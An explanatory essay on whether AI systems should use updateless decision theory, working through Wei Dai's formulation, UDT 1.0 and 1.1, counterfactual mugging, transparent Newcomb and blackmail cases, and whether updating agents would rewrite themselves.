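# Should AI systems use updateless decision theory, and do they still need updated probabilities?

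## What is being asked, and what does it take to follow the argument?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how an agent should choose when it observes something before it acts. On most accounts of rational choice, the agent updates its probabilities based on what it observed, then takes the act that looks best by the updated probabilities. An updateless agent instead uses the probabilities it held before the observation to pick a rule for responding to anything it might observe. It then does whatever the rule prescribes for what it actually observes.

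Wei Dai (2009) proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Updateless decision theories*, credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. The theory concerned AI from the start, and Dai begins by asking the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. Researchers still study it with AI in mind. Motivated by safety, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examined several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* to find out when agents keep their properties over time. A designer who takes the theory seriously has to decide whether an AI should choose this way, and whether an AI that did would still have a use for updated probabilities.

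### A program, its input and its output

Dai models the AI as a program with source code S. Its input is a string X containing all its memories and sensor data, not only the latest reading. It must return a string Y, which is its decision. Dai asks what S should be, so "run S" does not answer the question.

A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a program monitors a cold store. Each night a temperature alarm either sounds or stays quiet, and the program either calls an engineer or waits. The compressor has a fault on one night in ten. The alarm sounds on 90% of the nights with a fault and on 20% of the nights without one. Calling the engineer costs $100 and prevents any loss. Waiting costs nothing if the compressor works and $600 in spoiled food if it doesn't.

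A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the agent expects something. Before the program hears from the alarm, its probability for a fault is 0.1. This is its prior: the probability it holds before it takes a given observation into account. A conditional probability measures how strongly to expect one thing on the supposition of another, and the formula for it is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

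The chance of both a fault and an alarm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance of an alarm with no fault is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. So the alarm sounds with probability 0.27, and the probability of a fault given the alarm is 0.09 / 0.27, or one third. If the program receives the alarm signal and changes its probability of a fault from 0.1 to one third, it has updated (or "conditioned") on the alarm, and one third is its posterior. After a night with no alarm, the posterior is 0.01 / 0.73, a little over 1%. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to a particular observation, so the posterior from Monday's reading can serve as the prior for Tuesday's.

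Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and in this example we can measure it in dollars. The expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the traditional method in these terms. Once the alarm has sounded, waiting has an expected cost of one third of $600, or $200, while calling costs $100. After a quiet night, waiting has an expected cost of about $8.

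A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. Two observations and two actions give four policies, and each has an expected cost by the prior, worked out before the night begins:

| Policy | If the alarm sounds | If it stays quiet | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call | call | call | $100 |
| Always wait | wait | wait | $60 |
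| Follow the alarm | call | wait | $33 |
| Defy the alarm | wait | call | $127 |

The $33 comes from the 27% of nights when the program pays $100 for an engineer, plus the 1% when a fault goes unannounced and the food spoils.

### Two orders of work

An updating agent waits for the observation, computes a posterior and then compares acts. In the cold store, it hears the alarm, computes a posterior of one third, compares $100 with $200 and calls the engineer. It doesn't need to consider what it would have done if the alarm hadn't sounded.

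An updateless agent uses its prior to choose a policy, then looks up the act that policy prescribes. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the procedure for a later version of Dai's proposal. The algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and chooses the mapping with the highest. This calculation does not depend on any input. When an input arrives, the algorithm returns the output that the chosen mapping assigns to it. As long as it remembers that mapping, it has no more expected utilities to compute. In the cold store, the best mapping is "follow the alarm", so this agent calls the engineer too.

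Yudkowsky writes that the two methods yield identical policies in normal problems but can differ in some "Newcomblike" problems, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice or is linked to that choice in some other way besides its ordinary effects. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a simple example. An organiser flips a coin, shows the program the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The organiser also simulates the program to see what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the program gets nothing.

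There are again four policies. Answering "$10" on both results earns $10, answering "$20" on both earns $20, and either mixed policy earns $0. In the cold store, calling the engineer after an alarm costs $100 whatever the program would do on a quiet night. In the coin game, the value of an answer depends on what the program would say on the other result. Answering "$20" on heads is worth $20 if the program would also answer "$20" on tails, and nothing if it wouldn't. The answer on heads also helps determine what the program would have earned if the coin had landed tails. A counterfactual payoff is what a choice in one situation earns or costs in situations that did not arise.

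### Cause and evidence

The order of work is separate from an older dispute in decision theory about how an act bears on its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the dispute with a student who argues that he may as well not study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. The probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility must depend on the act, and philosophers disagree about which kind of dependence counts.

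An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it causes. *Causal decision theories*, a short article on the Alignment Forum, describes working this out by taking the universe as it stands when the agent acts, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. Suppose two people who think exactly alike are in separate rooms, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. An agent who follows CDT refuses, because her choice has no effect on what happens in the other room.

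Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that it is done, using ordinary conditional probabilities. If one of the two cooperates, that is strong evidence that her double has cooperated too. An agent who follows EDT therefore cooperates, as long as mutual cooperation is better for her than mutual refusal and the two are similar enough.

As philosophers usually state them, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both have the agent act on its updated probabilities. *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this as their main difference from UDT. But whole policies, like single acts, could be valued either by what they cause or by what they are evidence for, so choosing between causes and evidence doesn't settle whether to update. The article places Dai's version of UDT closer to EDT on the question of causes and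 evidence.

### Not knowing what day it is

A woman falls asleep with a fever on Friday night and wakes in a dark room. She may have slept until Saturday or until Sunday. She knows that the chemist is open on Saturday and closed on Sunday, but even if she knew every other fact about her town's week, she still wouldn't know whether to get up and go. She lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which person or copy one is, or what moment it is, rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports a metaphor from the literature that fits her situation, that of having a map but not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

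Such beliefs cause trouble for updating. On Friday evening she was certain of "today is Friday". Conditioning can never make her less certain of it, but she should have given up this belief by the time she wakes. Conditioning suits facts that stay fixed while evidence about them accumulates, whereas the truth of "today is Friday" changes from day to day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a general consensus had emerged by 2022 that the standard updating rules need to be amended or supplemented to handle these cases, though the proposed repairs differ.

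A program can be in the woman's position more easily than a person can. Two machines may run the same code on the same input, or one machine may run it twice. Dai has the program search each world it cares about for every place where S receives X, and there may be several. A program with that input might also try to work out which of those runs it is, and assign a probability to each answer. Philosophers have proposed competing rules for doing this, including SIA, which favours worlds with more observers in the same situation, and SSA, which treats the observer as a random member of a class of observers within each world.

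### The claim and its three parts

With these terms, the claim at issue is easy to state:

1. A well-designed AI should approximate the updateless standard of choice. Its behaviour should come as close as it can manage to the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior.
2. Such an AI would still compute posteriors from its sensor data, as working steps.
3. Beliefs about which copy or moment it is play no basic role in its choices.

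A standard of choice ranks a machine's behaviour regardless of how the machine arrives at it. By the updateless standard, "follow the alarm" is the best policy in the table above, and "always wait" is $27 a night worse. How well a design approximates the standard can then be measured by how much expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. In the cold store, a program that never lists policies, and simply conditions on the alarm and acts on the result, still meets the standard in full. Dai described the original algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected a real program to find its output by a cleverer method. A real program would need one, because two actions and thirty possible observations already produce more than a billion policies.

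The standard and the method can also differ in the other direction, since a program may produce the right posterior without ever conditioning on anything. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the program must state a probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. These fractions are exactly the posteriors, but the program could find this policy by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping whichever scored best. An observer who saw only the predictions could not tell which method had produced them.

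The "should" in the claim concerns which machine to build. Someone could accept the claim and leave open whether each of that machine's acts is rational. Some defenders of CDT, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, allow that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it leads to is irrational. They could advise an engineer to build an updateless machine and still call some of its acts irrational. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the suggestion that much of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and writers on LessWrong arises because they are trying to do different things.

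A person can accept one part of the claim and reject the rest. McAllister's procedure, taken literally, meets the updateless standard without computing posteriors. It scores the mappings, stores the best one and looks up the answer. Anyone who thought real machines could work that way, or by some other shortcut, would accept the standard and reject the prediction about working steps. An ordinary follower of CDT or EDT agrees that a machine should compute posteriors but rejects the updateless standard. She thinks the right act is the one that is best by the posterior, whatever policy looked best beforehand.

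Whether an agent needs self-location is a separate question from whether it should meet the updateless standard and whether it should compute posteriors. Suppose engineers build a program to protect the machine it runs on but not an identical machine next door. Its goal already refers to its own position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utilities, like beliefs, can be self-locating. A person might therefore accept the updateless standard, expect posteriors as working steps, and still hold that an agent with such a goal needs some notion of which machine it is. An updating agent, on the other hand, could try to avoid self-location altogether by conditioning only on statements about what the world is like, such as "at least one run of this program received X", and then acting on the posterior.

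The word "basic" also matters to the claim. A warehouse robot has to estimate which aisle it is in, and a scheduling program has to estimate the time. Under the claim, a machine can still compute such things as steps towards a good policy, just as it can compute the probability that a compressor is faulty. The claim is only that there can be a fact about which policy is best without the machine first settling which copy it is or what moment it is in.

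## How does an updateless agent choose?

A program S built to Dai's design starts by considering what would change if it returned the string Y, instead of some other string Z, on input X. The most immediate change is that any other program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue from there. Someone who knows the rest of that program can trace what it does next. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y.

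The choice also affects programs that never call S. Suppose an engineer rewrites S in another programming language, and the new version always gives the same output as S on the same input. If S returns Y on X, the rewrite must also return Y on X, even though no signal passes between them. Dai calls this kind of effect a logical consequence. The link may be partial, since another program might return only the first bit of S's output or agree with S on only some inputs.

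Dai extends this to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An AI that cares about spoiled food then has preferences about how that program runs. Dai considers translating preferences about the world faithfully into preferences about programs a major open problem. The AI usually won't know which program its universe is, so the designer gives S a list of world-programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Dai's suggested default covers every mathematical structure, but the programs in the post's examples are only a few lines long.

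The designer also gives S a utility function, which takes the histories of all the world-programs' runs together and returns one number. How much the agent cares about one world can therefore depend on what happens in another. For example, a collector might want a painting to survive in at least one world and not mind whether it survives in two. If the agent's preferences about each world are independent of the others, the designer can give each run a utility and each program a probability, and these probabilities are the agent's prior.

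S uses a subroutine, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", to predict how the world-programs would run under each possible output. Given an input and a candidate output, the subroutine returns a probability for every possible combination of histories. Dai doesn't explain how it works, because reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem, and he assumes that some solution exists. In McAllister's restatement, the subroutine need not read the world-programs' source code as long as it has enough information to assign probabilities to their runs. For each output, S multiplies the utility of each combination of histories by its probability and adds up the results. It then returns the output with the highest total.

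The cold store shows how this works without an update. Its nights divide into four world-programs: fault and alarm (probability 0.09), fault and no alarm (0.01), no fault and alarm (0.18), and no fault and no alarm (0.72). Only two of the four programs give S the input "alarm". Answering "call" costs $100 in both, which adds (0.09 + 0.18) × $100 = $27 to the expected cost. Answering "wait" costs $600 if there is a fault and nothing otherwise, which adds 0.09 × $600 = $54. The nights without an alarm add the same amount to both figures, so S can ignore them. An updating agent would set the probabilities of those nights to zero and divide the other two by their sum, 0.27, turning $27 and $54 into $100 and $200. Dai's program skips that step and still calls the engineer, because $27 is less than $54.

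### Finding its own calls

The calculation goes wrong if it leaves out a place where S's output has an effect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose S models the other player as an unrelated machine that cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so S defects. The other program does the same, and each gets 1. If S instead models the other player as also running S, it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

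What S must recognise is hard to specify in general. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether S would still recognise its double if the double were written in another programming language or its code were disguised. Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough. They describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating against this opponent has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting has 1.4, but a program that searched only for exact copies of itself would not detect that the opponent's choice is correlated with its own.

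Soares and Fallenstein describe a "proof-based" UDT that uses a theorem prover to search for a policy. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each available policy, it looks for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the environment yields that outcome if the agent's algorithm returns that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. Against an identical copy, the algorithm finds no proof that either choice yields 3, but it can prove that cooperating yields 2. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because finding a proof includes identifying them.

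This version can't run on any real computer, since it would need an oracle to detect when no proof exists. It also handles chance poorly. If cooperating leads to a good outcome only 80% of the time, there is no proof that cooperating leads to it.

### Three formulas

The differences between EDT and the two versions of UDT are easiest to see in symbols. Let A be the agent's action and a one particular action. Let O be the agent's observation and o what it actually observes. U is utility, and E(U | B) is the expected utility supposing that B is true, calculated from the prior. "Argmax" picks the option that makes the expression after it largest.

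EDT: do argmax over a of E(U | A = a, O = o)

UDT 1.0: do argmax over a of E(U | S(o) = a)

UDT 1.1: find f\* = argmax over f of E(U | S = f), then do f\*(o)

CDT uses the same formula as EDT, except that it treats the act as an intervention, cut off from its usual causes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the step from EDT to UDT 1.0 as dropping the observations. In the UDT 1.0 formula, o remains only as an input. "S(o) = a" means that the program returns a when given o, which can be true even in a world where o never happens.

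In the cold store, an EDT agent supposes that the alarm has sounded and compares the $100 cost of calling the engineer with the $200 cost of waiting. A UDT 1.0 agent supposes only that S would answer an alarm in a certain way. If S waits on quiet nights, the agent compares the $33 cost of "follow the alarm" with the $60 cost of "always wait". A UDT 1.1 agent compares all four policies at once. All three agents call the engineer when the alarm sounds, and choosing answers one at a time or all together makes no difference here.

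### Two copies, two numbers

In February 2010, Dai published a case where it does make a difference. Someone copies you and gives each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each copy must choose option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

UDT 1.0 receives the input "1" and works out what follows if S(1) = A. The answer depends on what this implies about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so the copies always match and can't win. If it implies S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and both options appear to win $10. The options tie, so the program might as well return A. The other copy, on receiving "2", follows the same reasoning and also returns A, so they both get nothing.

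UDT 1.1 puts its number aside and lists the ways S could respond to both inputs:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, say in favour of the third row. Each copy looks at its number only after choosing the policy. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B, so they win.

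UDT 1.0 can succeed in this example if its mathematical intuition subroutine starts with the right predictions. If the subroutine predicts that S(2) = B whatever S(1) turns out to be, the copy with input "1" calculates that A wins and B loses, so it outputs A. If the subroutine also predicts that S(1) = A whatever S(2) is, the other copy outputs B. So the example doesn't prove that every UDT 1.0 agent fails. But whoever wrote those predictions into the subroutine had already chosen the policy, so the coordination didn't come from UDT 1.0's formula.

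UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when there is no tie. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that in the coin game with answers of $10 and $20, it can settle for $10, depending on its prior. Suppose the program has seen heads and assigns probability q to answering "$10" on tails, whatever it answers now. Answering "$10" then has an expected value of 10q, and answering "$20" has an expected value of 20(1 − q), so "$10" looks better if q is above two thirds. If the program is equally pessimistic about its answer on heads when it sees tails, it answers "$10" then too, which makes its low expectations correct. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem because it compares whole policies.

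Dai's repair depends on the copies having the same source code and preferences. Two programs written by different engineers might list the policies in different orders and break the tie in opposite ways. Dai did not have a general method for agents with different code or goals, and suspected that logical links between agents might not be enough to produce one.

### A standard too large to compute

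McAllister states both versions compactly. Write H for a combination of histories, one for each world-program, and M for the mathematical intuition. UDT 1.0 gives each output Y on input X the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, H) U(H),

where the sum runs over every H. M(X, Y, H) is the probability of H if the algorithm returns Y on input X. UDT 1.1 instead scores each mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, H) U(H).

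Here M(f, H) is the probability of H if the algorithm implements f, so the input no longer appears in the score.

AlephNeil's LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) puts the same idea in terms of games. Once a player's strategy is fixed, every branch of the game has a probability and a utility at its end, so the player can compare strategies without first ruling out any branches. In this version, a strategy can assign probabilities to actions instead of picking a single action, and a game can include "telepathic robots", whose behaviour depends on what the player would do in some situation, even if the player never reaches it.

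An agent with n possible actions and m possible observations has n^m deterministic policies, and m is very large for any useful machine. A single byte of input can take 256 values, so a program that reads one byte and has two possible outputs has 2^256 policies, or roughly 10^77. UDT 1.0 makes fewer comparisons because it considers only the two possible outputs for the input it has received. However, its mathematical intuition must still estimate how S would behave on the other 255 inputs wherever they affect the result.

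So UDT 1.1 can only serve as a standard. A comment under Dai's post describes this standard as a giant lookup table of the best output for every input, which S's creator would write if they had enough time and computing power. Soares and Fallenstein defend this sort of definition, arguing that people who can't formally state what it means to find the best decision are probably not ready to build practical methods for finding it.

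### Origins and close relatives

Puzzles about self-locating belief, often called anthropic puzzles, led Dai to the theory. In January 1999, Dai posted an early version of UDASSA, a proposal for assigning probabilities to being a particular observer, to a mailing list. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* says that UDASSA "seems to be" a precursor to the theory. In March 2006, Dai sent the same list a message on "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", which he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". The 2009 design avoids the question these puzzles raise, because S picks one output for all the places where it receives X.

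The immediate prompt for Dai's post was Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", which Yudkowsky had discussed but not yet published. The post was partly a guess at what that theory would say. The two theories turned out to differ in how they treat observations. An earlier revision of *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an agent following timeless decision theory does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed, while an agent following UDT does what it would have committed to without any of those observations.

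Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in UDT. The first is "policy selection", their name for what the third formula does. The second is to consider what would happen if the agent's algorithm, and not only its physical act, had a different output. A CDT agent that compared policies by their physical effects would be updateless, but would still defect against an identical copy.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds on the idea about algorithms. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. This is close to Dai's question about S. According to the earlier revision of the LessWrong article, FDT lacks the repair that turned UDT 1.0 into UDT 1.1, although one could write a version of FDT that compares policies. The same revision reports that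 Rob Bensinger had heard UDT described as "FDT + a theory of anthropics".

Both theories also depart from a simple reading of EDT in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. A simple EDT agent refrains from smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does better than EDT here. AlephNeil argues that UDT also recommends smoking, because the decision-maker controls what S contains and can disregard any influence the lesion is supposed to have had on the code. One reader replied that this seemed like cheating. The objection has some merit, because AlephNeil's answer removes the lesion's influence on the choice, which is part of the problem.

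Dai and the proponents of FDT disagree about how to work out what a different output would lead to. The LessWrong article quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's emphasis on reasoning with something like a causal graph. Dai would rather condition on the output, as EDT does, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), which presents FDT to philosophers, concedes that the theory will need a substantial account of what would follow if an algorithm had a different output, and of when two algorithms are similar.

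In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill cites an argument that no probability function can do what FDT requires, because any such function must be certain of logical facts and everything they entail. The argument is also a problem for Dai's mathematical intuition. If S is deterministic, it has exactly one output on X. For every other Y, "S(X) = Y" is a mathematical falsehood, like "2 + 2 = 5". A reasoner who knew all of mathematics would give it probability zero, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero.

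Soares and Fallenstein show how proof-based UDT can misjudge a program that always returns "Low", though "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never returns "Medium". Anything follows from a false supposition, so one can also prove that the program would earn 3 if it returned "Medium". Proof-based UDT may then name "Medium" as the program's best policy. An agent that uses proof-based UDT avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would reject some policy, it would adopt that policy, which contradicts the proof. Dai prefers an approach that keeps the agent uncertain of its own output while it deliberates, so that each candidate has a probability above zero.

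## Why would a designer want an AI that does not update?

When the alarm sounds in the cold store, an updating agent and an updateless agent both call the engineer, so a designer could build either. The case for the updateless AI rests on problems where the two act differently. The best known comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts choices very well, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 if asked. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, and it will never meet Omega again.

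Dai wrote the problem as a short program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The AI starts with a balance of $100. On heads, the program runs S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S answers "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would answer to "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If Omega never errs, the results are:

| S's answer to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
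|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An updateless agent compares an expected $5,050 from paying with $100 from refusing, so it pays. An updating agent that sees heads gives tails a probability of zero, so it compares $0 from paying with $100 from refusing, and refuses. It refuses whether it follows CDT or EDT, because an agent that is certain of heads gives no weight to a reward on tails, even if paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have given that reward.

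Paying can be the better policy even if Omega often predicts wrongly. Suppose Omega is right with probability r, both about agents who would pay and about agents who would refuse. Paying then has an expected balance of 50 + 5,000r, and refusing has 5,100 − 5,000r, so paying is better whenever r exceeds 50.5%.

Nesov chose the details to rule out the easy reasons for paying. The deal happens only once, so paying earns nothing later. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of many-worlds quantum mechanics, so the agent can't justify paying by pointing to other selves who collect the prize.

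A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a more everyday version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. The ticket loses, and he asks you for the $100. Another reader thought you would owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have to go on living next to Bob, and he might have given you the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Omega's offer is the harder case because it has neither feature.

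### Transparent boxes and blackmail

In counterfactual mugging, the agent must decide whether to give up money for a prize it already knows it won't get. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Wolfgang Schwarz describes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if a demon has predicted that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

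Suppose the demon predicts what the participant would do on seeing the million, and is correct 99% of the time. A participant who takes only the right-hand box if it holds the million, but takes both if it is empty, has an expected gain of $990,010. One who always takes both has an expected gain of $11,000. Yet anyone who has updated on seeing the million compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both.

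Soares and Fallenstein describe two cases in which someone blackmails an AI that trades shares. In one, a researcher who has the AI's source code can release a virus that will cost him and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an updating AI pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher never releases the virus against an AI that has a policy of refusing.

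The other case is a problem only for agents that follow EDT. The AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent that has received it reasons that paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays. Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing. A CDT agent refuses even after updating, because paying can't undo a scandal.

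### A plan the agent won't keep

Before the coin lands, an updating agent that knows Omega's terms agrees with the updateless agent that paying on heads is the better plan, worth $4,950 more on average than refusing. Once the updating agent sees heads, it refuses to pay. It therefore lacks dynamic consistency, the property of never wanting to abandon a plan one earlier judged best.

Changing a plan in response to new information is often sensible, but a policy already allows for that information. In the cold store, the best plan made in the evening covers what to do if the alarm sounds, so hearing the alarm gives the program no reason to abandon it. The agent had likewise planned for both "heads" and "tails", so it learns nothing from "heads" that it hadn't taken into account.

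The inconsistency can cost money. Nesov suggests that someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if he refused to pay Omega. With the numbers in Dai's program, an updating agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on an arrangement that made it pay Omega, while an updateless agent would pay Omega without needing one.

An AI that can edit its own code can commit itself without a contract. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that is about to be copied and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If it doesn't change, both will defect and each will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, each will get 2. A CDT agent would therefore choose to stop using CDT. Even if a designer has carefully checked an AI's decision procedure, the AI may have good reason to replace it.

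Demski's work on trust between an agent and its successors addresses this worry. Researchers call a design "tiling" if an agent with that design would choose to build successors that share the relevant properties. Since his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport, Demski has been working towards another theorem about this property. He also wants to extend the work to trust between people and AIs that use different concepts to describe the world, where he thinks UDT's need for a prior may be an especially serious drawback.

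### Would an updating AI repair itself?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that leaving an updating AI to make itself updateless would fix only some of the problem, even if the AI has a reason to do so. A CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate if it gets the chance before it is copied. If it misses that chance, it won't rewrite itself later, because each copy now regards the other's choice as something it can't affect. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but it now calculates the effects of its choice from a later starting point.

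More generally, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will choose to act from then on as CDT would have recommended at t. It will do well in problems of this kind that begin after t, and badly in those that began earlier.

In counterfactual mugging, this means that the AI must not yet know how the coin landed, though Omega may already have tossed it. A CDT agent must also be able to change its code before Omega makes its prediction.

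| When the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| It hasn't seen the coin, and Omega hasn't made its prediction | Rewrites itself to pay | Rewrites itself to pay |
| It hasn't seen the coin, but Omega has already made its prediction from the old code | Leaves its code alone | Rewrites itself to pay |
| It has seen heads | Leaves its code alone | Leaves its code alone |

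An updateless agent whose prior treats the coin as fair pays in all three situations. The EDT agent's answer in the second row assumes that it treats rewriting itself as evidence that Omega predicted the rewrite. Once the agent has seen heads, that evidence doesn't affect its choice.

A designer may have practical reasons to worry about the second row. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with a copy of an AI's original source code could put it in a problem that began in its past. In their "retro blackmail" case, the researcher with the virus has such a copy. The AI then has a chance to patch itself to always refuse to pay, and the researcher knows this before he decides whether to release the virus.

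A CDT agent rejects the patch. It reasons that the researcher bases his prediction on the old copy, which the patch can't affect. If he has concluded that the agent will pay, the patch only raises its loss from $100 million to $150 million. The researcher can predict this reasoning from the source code, so he releases the virus. If the AI were sure that its simulated counterpart would avoid the patch, it would even pay $49 million to do the same.

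Making CDT updateless doesn't solve this problem. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based version of CDT for AI systems. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an updateless variant of CDT refuses in the ordinary virus case but still pays in retro blackmail, because it assumes it can't control the prediction made from the old code. To refuse, the agent also needs UDT's other idea, that its choice determines the output of every copy of its algorithm.

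The third row is harder to turn into advice for a designer. Someone who writes the AI's code before learning how the coin landed expects to gain $4,950 by making the AI pay. Someone who already knows that it landed heads expects to lose $100 by doing so. A designer's interests therefore favour an AI that ignores observations it will make later. They don't necessarily favour one that ignores facts the designer already knew when writing the code, so it is a separate question what the AI's prior should contain.

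### A larger set of policies

Soares and Fallenstein also have an argument that doesn't depend on whether an agent could rewrite itself. They claim that an agent that selects policies can always act like one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse isn't always true.

An updating agent follows a policy, because it does something definite in response to each observation. An updateless agent compares all the available policies, including that one, and picks the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. Its policy therefore has an expected utility at least as high as the updating agent's, judged by the prior. The two are equal in the cold store example. In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent's policy is worth $5,050 in expectation and the updating agent's is worth $100.

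The proof is short because it assumes most of what is in dispute. It measures both agents by the prior, but a defender of updating denies that the prior is the right measure once the coin has landed. It also assumes that the result depends only on which action the agent gives for each observation. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who punishes agents for following FDT and gives good options to those who follow CDT. An engineer in that world would be wise not to build an FDT agent. UDT agents could be punished in the same way, and if they were punished for using UDT itself, no choice of policy would avoid it.

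The argument also doesn't imply that an updateless agent always pays. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so refusing is better if p is more than about a third. Nesov replied, correctly, that an agent commits to paying only in the exact situation he described, but No-mega's reward depends on what the agent would do in that situation. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends on how much probability its prior gives to meeting No-mega.

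### What counts as a decision problem

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski proposed that anyone who poses a decision problem should give a definite account of how agents come to be in it. He calls this account the "construction", and he would judge agents by how well they do in the construction as a whole.

In 2026, he developed this idea into what he calls the design stance, on which a decision procedure is something a person builds and puts into problems to see how it performs. He contrasts this with an advice stance, on which a theorist tells someone who already has certain beliefs and options what to do. On the design stance, a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome, perhaps with some randomness. The function can call the procedure several times as it runs, each time supplying some beliefs and a list of actions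 and getting an action back. It can't read the procedure's source code, which excludes Schwarz's punisher.

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging fits this definition. It takes S and returns a balance. It calls S with "heads" when the coin lands heads, and if Omega predicts by simulation, the program also calls S with "heads" when the coin lands tails.

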